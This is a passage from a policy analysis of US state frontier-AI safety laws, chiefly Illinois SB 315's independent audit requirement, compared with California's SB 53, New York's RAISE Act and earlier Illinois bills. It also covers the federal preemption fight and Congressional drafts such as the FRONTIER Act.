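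Curran voted for the rewrite in committee the next day, when it passed 13–0, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026), and he later co-sponsored the bill. The rewrite would require auditors to show some competence. But SB 315 creates no license or list of approved auditors, so the developer would first decide whether an auditor is competent enough, and the attorney general could challenge that decision only afterward.

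Jeremy Kudon, executive director of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, also objected that audits are an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. The $500 million revenue threshold mostly addresses this concern, since a company that size can afford lawyers. Kudon replied that $500 million is "actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry, and that small companies building on large open models could fall under the law's definition of a frontier developer. They might, but they would not need an audit unless their revenue exceeded the threshold.

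Kudon's other objection was that Illinois had broken with the plan for three states to follow "the same framework" in the first year of such laws. Illinois did add a duty that California and New York lack, but it doesn't conflict with theirs. A developer can comply with all three laws and needs only one audit a year. New York had already departed from California by setting up its own office with the power to write rules. Kudon's argument would be stronger if several states adopted differing audit requirements.

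Didech said that House legal staff and a working group of lawmakers had looked into whether capable auditors existed. He said they were comfortable keeping the requirement because there were a growing number of "small boutique firms" as well as large international accounting firms. A year earlier, California's committee had thought the industry needed until 2030. Didech may be right that enough firms exist, particularly as only a handful of developers will need one. But the boutique firms may depend heavily on a single client, and the accounting firms will have to hire or borrow expertise in AI safety. His answer also doesn't address TechNet's complaint about standards.

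Some supporters of the bill thought it required too little. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Capitol News Illinois in an email that transparency, testing and auditing should be "foundational safeguards" and not the most that the law requires. He worried that modest standards could become permanent.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which will both have to pay for audits, supported SB 315. Anthropic said the bill turned practices that leading companies already follow voluntarily into a baseline for everyone, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). It listed publishing a safety protocol, reporting transparently and protecting whistleblowers. OpenAI praised the bill as "reverse federalism", in which states lead the way to a national framework.

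Neither statement mentions audits, so they are better evidence of support for the bill as a whole than of support for its audit provisions. Anthropic also asked for the May amendments, as did the Secure AI Project, Senate Republicans and the emergency management agency. Those amendments clarified auditors' qualifications and added protections for confidential information, but it isn't clear who asked for which change.

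### A liability shield without an audit

Another Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444 (the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*), would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms" without requiring anyone to check their safety protocols. These harms included the deaths of 100 people from a biological weapon that a model helped to create. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model and publish a transparency report. The developer would have lost the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it was merely careless.

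Under HB 3506, a court would have considered the quality of a developer's protocol as one factor in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. SB 3444, by contrast, required only a "high-level summary" of seven topics. Under that bill, a company could have followed a weak protocol, carelessly released a dangerous model and owed the victims nothing.

The shield would have given companies a reason to keep their promises, since a developer that skipped a promised test could have lost its protection. But the lapse might have been discovered only after a disaster, when victims' lawyers went through the company's records. A developer could also have qualified by accepting the European Union's safety rules or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. The federal evaluation would have added some outside scrutiny, but companies could have chosen another route. The bill was in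 committee on May 22, according to BillTrack50 (2026). SB 315 has no such shield and expressly preserves people's rights under other laws.

### How a skipped test could come to light

Suppose a developer large enough to be covered by all these laws promises in its protocol to test every model, before release, for its ability to help build biological weapons. In March 2028 it falls behind schedule and releases a new model without running the test. Skipping the test would violate SB 53, the final RAISE Act and SB 315, and it would have violated every version of HB 3506 had that bill passed.

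The first clue might come from the company's own report. All three enacted laws require a report at release that summarizes the company's risk assessments and their results. A careful reader who compared it with the protocol might notice that the biological test was missing, though the summary could be too general to show this. If the company claimed to have run the test, it would also be breaking the ban on misleading statements. HB 3506's periodic reports could have provided a similar clue, but weeks or months after the release.

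An employee might also report a violation of the law. SB 53 and SB 315 protect employees who do so if they are responsible for managing these risks. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. HB 3506 protected employees who reported critical risks, so it might not have covered someone who reported a skipped test, which doesn't necessarily show that a model is dangerous.

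If no reader or employee noticed, the outcome would depend on the audit:

| Law or draft | Would an auditor check? | Who would see the finding? |
|---|---|---|
| HB 3506 as introduced | Yes, every year | The public, within 90 days of the report's completion; the attorney general could read redacted parts |
| HB 3506, Amendment 1 | Yes, with experts in compliance and technical safety | Same as introduced |
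| HB 3506, Amendment 2 | Yes, with the same experts | The company; the attorney general on request |
| SB 53 | No | No audit report |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 | No | No audit report |
| SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The public and state officials, within 30 days of the company receiving the report, subject to redactions |

Amendment 2 would have worked reasonably well if the attorney general had asked every large developer for its report each year.

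Under SB 315, the auditor should report the lapse, because skipping a promised test for biological weapons is almost certainly a material deviation. The company could try to redact the finding, arguing that it would tell criminals which model to misuse. It would have to describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely could, but state officials would receive the same redacted text and might struggle to judge whether the reason was genuine.

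HB 3506 would have given the auditor better evidence because it would have required developers to keep detailed test records, making a missing record suspicious. SB 315 has no equivalent rule, so a company could say that it had run the test and kept only a brief note of the result.

Even a good audit might come many months after the release. By then, anyone who wanted to misuse the model would have had time to try, and the developer could not recall an open-weight model. The audit would mainly discourage the developer from skipping the next test.

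The company could also avoid a violation by deleting the promise from its protocol before the release, which would leave an auditor with no broken promise to report. SB 53 and SB 315 would make the company publish and justify the change, while HB 3506 would have required only publication. Any pressure to restore the test would have to come from people who read the new protocol and objected.

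## What the fight over federal preemption meant for state bills

Congress could override Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit begins in 2028. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law displaces any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption. Members of Congress have been trying to preempt state AI laws since May 2025, but as of December 2026 Congress has not passed a preemption law.

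### The case for a single federal rule

Developers train a frontier model once and release it across the country, so they can't easily follow one safety protocol in Illinois and another in Texas. The strictest large state may therefore set the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote for its legislators. Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists restraining such outlier states among the usual reasons for Congress to preempt state law. Another is to draw on federal expertise, especially on national security. That reason is strong here because a state emergency agency doesn't have classified intelligence about biological weapons programs.

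Small differences between state laws also cost money. California allows 15 days to report most safety incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A company can comply with all three by using the shortest deadline, but its lawyers have to check every new state's definitions, and two states might one day impose incompatible duties. States have introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), though few concern frontier models. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that experience with other digital technologies had shown a patchwork of state rules to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

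President Trump's main argument for preemption is competition with China. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reports that he has said it is too risky to let states clutter the rules for an industry that is driving the economy. If the American lead is short, even a modest delay could matter. The argument is stronger against a release ban like SB 1047's than against a disclosure law like SB 53.

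### The case for state action

Preempting state laws leaves a gap unless Congress replaces them with its own rules. When Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The Carnegie Endowment found that Congress doesn't usually preempt state law without a federal replacement.

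States can also try out rules before the whole country adopts them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" for AI legislation. Illinois's audits should show whether enough competent auditors exist and whether readers learn anything useful from a redacted report. If the audits are worthless, Illinois can repeal the requirement, and other states will know not to copy it.

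Didech agrees with much of the case for a federal rule. He told NBC News that "the states shouldn't be doing this" and that a federal approach would be the best way to regulate catastrophic risks. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* quotes those remarks as an argument against SB 315. But according to the law firm Akerman, Didech also said that Congress had not taken up the issue and that the technology was moving so fast that states had "no choice but to step in". In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, he said that laws like SB 315 make it "more likely for the federal government to pass something".

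Didech's prediction is plausible. State laws give companies a reason to ask Congress for a single standard, and companies that already comply with a state rule have less to lose from a federal version. The Carnegie Endowment found that federal regulation is most likely when supporters of regulation can compromise with an industry coalition. The risk for Didech is that companies might get preemption while accepting only a weaker federal law.

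SB 315 has a clause that prepares for a federal law. The state's emergency management agency may designate federal rules as "substantially equivalent", and a developer that follows those rules then counts as complying with SB 315. To qualify, the federal rules must require equivalent incident reports and independent audits, and address catastrophic risk in a similar way. A developer that broke the designated rules would also break Illinois law. Akerman points out that the state attorney general could therefore potentially enforce them even if federal officials did not.

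### The moratorium and the December order

The first serious attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium that House Republicans put into the 2025 budget bill. It would have generally stopped states from enforcing laws that restrict or regulate AI models and automated decision systems, except for laws that made AI easier to build or use. It contained no federal safety rules to replace the state laws. State legislators from Virginia, Colorado, Minnesota and elsewhere signed an open letter opposing it, which Hester and Marcus (2025) adapted into *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States Off at the Knees*. Supporters offered to shorten the moratorium to five years, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it in July 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

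Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered a problem. It also threatened to restrict broadband and other grants to states with AI laws. An earlier draft called SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law", according to The New Republic.

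An executive order can't void a state law by itself, because it only directs federal agencies. The government would have to persuade a court that the state law conflicted with the Constitution or with a federal statute, and Congress has passed no statute that preempts frontier AI laws. Akerman expects challengers of SB 315 to rely on constitutional arguments that the law forces companies to speak, is too vague, and burdens interstate commerce.

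Akerman thinks SB 315 would probably survive all three challenges. Courts tend to accept laws that make businesses disclose uncontroversial facts, and they tolerate more vagueness in civil rules than in criminal ones. The commerce argument puts the complaint about a patchwork of state laws in legal terms. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court called for "extreme caution" before courts strike down state laws that don't discriminate against other states. So supporters of a single national market, even if they are right about policy, will probably have to persuade Congress.

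According to the Associated Press, the White House had given no sign as of mid-June 2026 that it had gone to court against a state AI law or withheld any money. Akerman, however, reports that the United States joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, and that Colorado repealed the law before it took effect. Both accounts can be correct if the Associated Press meant only suits that the government had started. Neither reports a federal suit over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

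The Colorado case shows that federal pressure may work without a court ruling, but it is weak evidence about frontier AI laws. Colorado's governor had doubts about the law from the start, and Akerman thinks the state might have repealed it anyway. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, by contrast, strongly supported SB 315.

### The federal bills of 2026

The White House set out what it wanted from Congress in March 2026, in a document it called a "national policy framework". Its main request was for a federal law overriding state AI rules at odds with the administration's approach. It also asked for legislation on children, intellectual property and free speech.

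On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more detailed proposal, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people sell and use AI. Unlike the moratorium, the draft included federal safety rules, with protocols, incident reports and independent audits. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that many of the state efforts "reflect serious work" but that the risks "don't stop at state lines".

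Trahan's office said the draft would have "federalized" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State attorneys general would have enforced the federal rules, but state legislatures could not have added to them. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

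Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. It would set "a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing, and reporting of catastrophic risk", according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The new version would preempt state law only on the catastrophic risks it addresses, leaving states free to regulate child safety, privacy and consumer protection, according to Trahan's office. This limit won over Public Knowledge, which had objected to the draft.

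The narrower clause would still displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, because they are mainly about catastrophic risk. The House referred the federal bill to committee the day its sponsors introduced it, and it was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating a stricter bill, according to a Reuters story cited by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the federal government block the release of unsafe models, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court. It would also override state AI laws, but the senators had published no text by mid-September. A supporter of SB 1047 might accept the loss of state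 laws in exchange for a federal power to block releases, since no state has enacted a release ban.

Trahan's proposed revisions of November 19 would instead keep state rules that are stronger than the federal ones, as would the outline of another federal bill, the SAFE AI Act. This answers Carson's complaint about a ceiling but gives up much of the uniformity that companies want. Courts or regulators might also have to decide which rule is stronger. Illinois has a shorter reporting deadline than the June draft, for example, but the draft called for more frequent audits.

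As of December 2026, SB 53 is in force, and no federal statute prevents the New York and Illinois laws from taking effect. Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027. Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed by then will die, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. The change of control may help proposals that keep stronger state rules, but Trump could still veto them.

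### The moratorium and HB 3506

The moratorium didn't cause HB 3506 to miss its deadline. The bill went back to the Rules Committee on April 11, 2025, more than a month before the May 13 congressional committee meeting whose papers contain the moratorium's text. A document opposing the moratorium on the New York State Senate's website links to the text in those papers. Hester and Marcus published their protest on May 19.

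There is no evidence that the moratorium discouraged Illinois lawmakers from reviving the bill that spring, though it could have. It evidently didn't deter the Michigan Republican Sarah Lightner, who introduced a bill with yearly audits in late June, while the moratorium was still before the Senate. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) compared her bill with SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would have covered developers that had spent at least $100 million in total on training and at least $5 million on one model. The amended HB 3506 has the same thresholds, so the two bills may well share a source.

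Even after the December order, Didech proposed both audits and a release ban in HB 4705, which he filed the next month.

### Why other states followed SB 53

The federal threat gave states a reason to write similar laws, which would make the complaint about a patchwork of state rules less convincing. The timing in New York fits this explanation, since Hochul agreed to replace the RAISE Act's text with one close to SB 53 in the month Trump signed his order. But the objection she gave in her signing memorandum was that the original text was not specific enough.

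States had also begun moving away from release bans before the threat of preemption. HB 3506 left out SB 1047's ban in February 2025, three months before the moratorium appeared. Phillips-Robins and Singer attribute the states' new focus on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. The Associated Press found that state lawmakers had stepped back from broader AI bills after governors who considered them too hard on the industry vetoed or derailed them.

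The Illinois sponsors said they were responding to federal inaction. Legislators modeled SB 315 on the California and New York laws, hoping to further a national standard, according to Capitol News Illinois. Asked about Trump's threat, Senator Edly-Allen told the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." The law firm Akerman reads the clause on equivalent federal rules as a response to the order. The clause lets Illinois present its law as temporary, but no sponsor is on record as giving that reason for it.

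Companies also wanted the laws to match. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told WIRED that the company's AI policy now centered on passing a series of similar state laws. According to Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published a plan in June 2026 for a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws. The threat of preemption may have made similar state laws more attractive to legislators, but the SB 1047 veto and the companies' support for such laws explain more of the convergence.

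### What the federal drafts took from the states

The influence of state laws on Congress is much easier to show. The June draft's main provisions closely track the state laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum found when it compared them:

| Provision | Federal draft, June 2026 | Closest state law |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | SB 53: same |
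| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | SB 53: same, but from a single incident |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | SB 53: same |
| Audits | Within a year, then every six months, by a licensed body | SB 315: yearly, with no license |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation | SB 53: $1 million per violation |
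| Power to write further rules | Secretary of Commerce | RAISE Act: a state office |

The draft also improved on the state laws in places. Its definition of a safety incident didn't require anyone to have been hurt, so a developer might have had to report stolen model weights before a thief could use them. Its auditors would have judged whether a company's precautions were adequate, whereas Illinois's auditors check only whether the company followed its own protocol. A company that followed a weak protocol could therefore have failed the federal audit. The licensing system would have partly addressed TechNet's complaint that Illinois had no standards for auditors.

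Illinois probably had less influence on the audit provisions than this comparison suggests. The text in *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) is dated June 2, only six days after the Illinois House passed SB 315. Virginia legislators had already considered a licensing system like the federal one, though the law they passed only ordered a study of the idea.

HB 3506 had no clear influence on the federal bills, though the FRONTIER Act resembles it in one respect. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the act's sponsors, says the act ties coverage to a developer's spending on AI research and development. HB 3506 also based coverage on spending, but it counted only the cost of computing.
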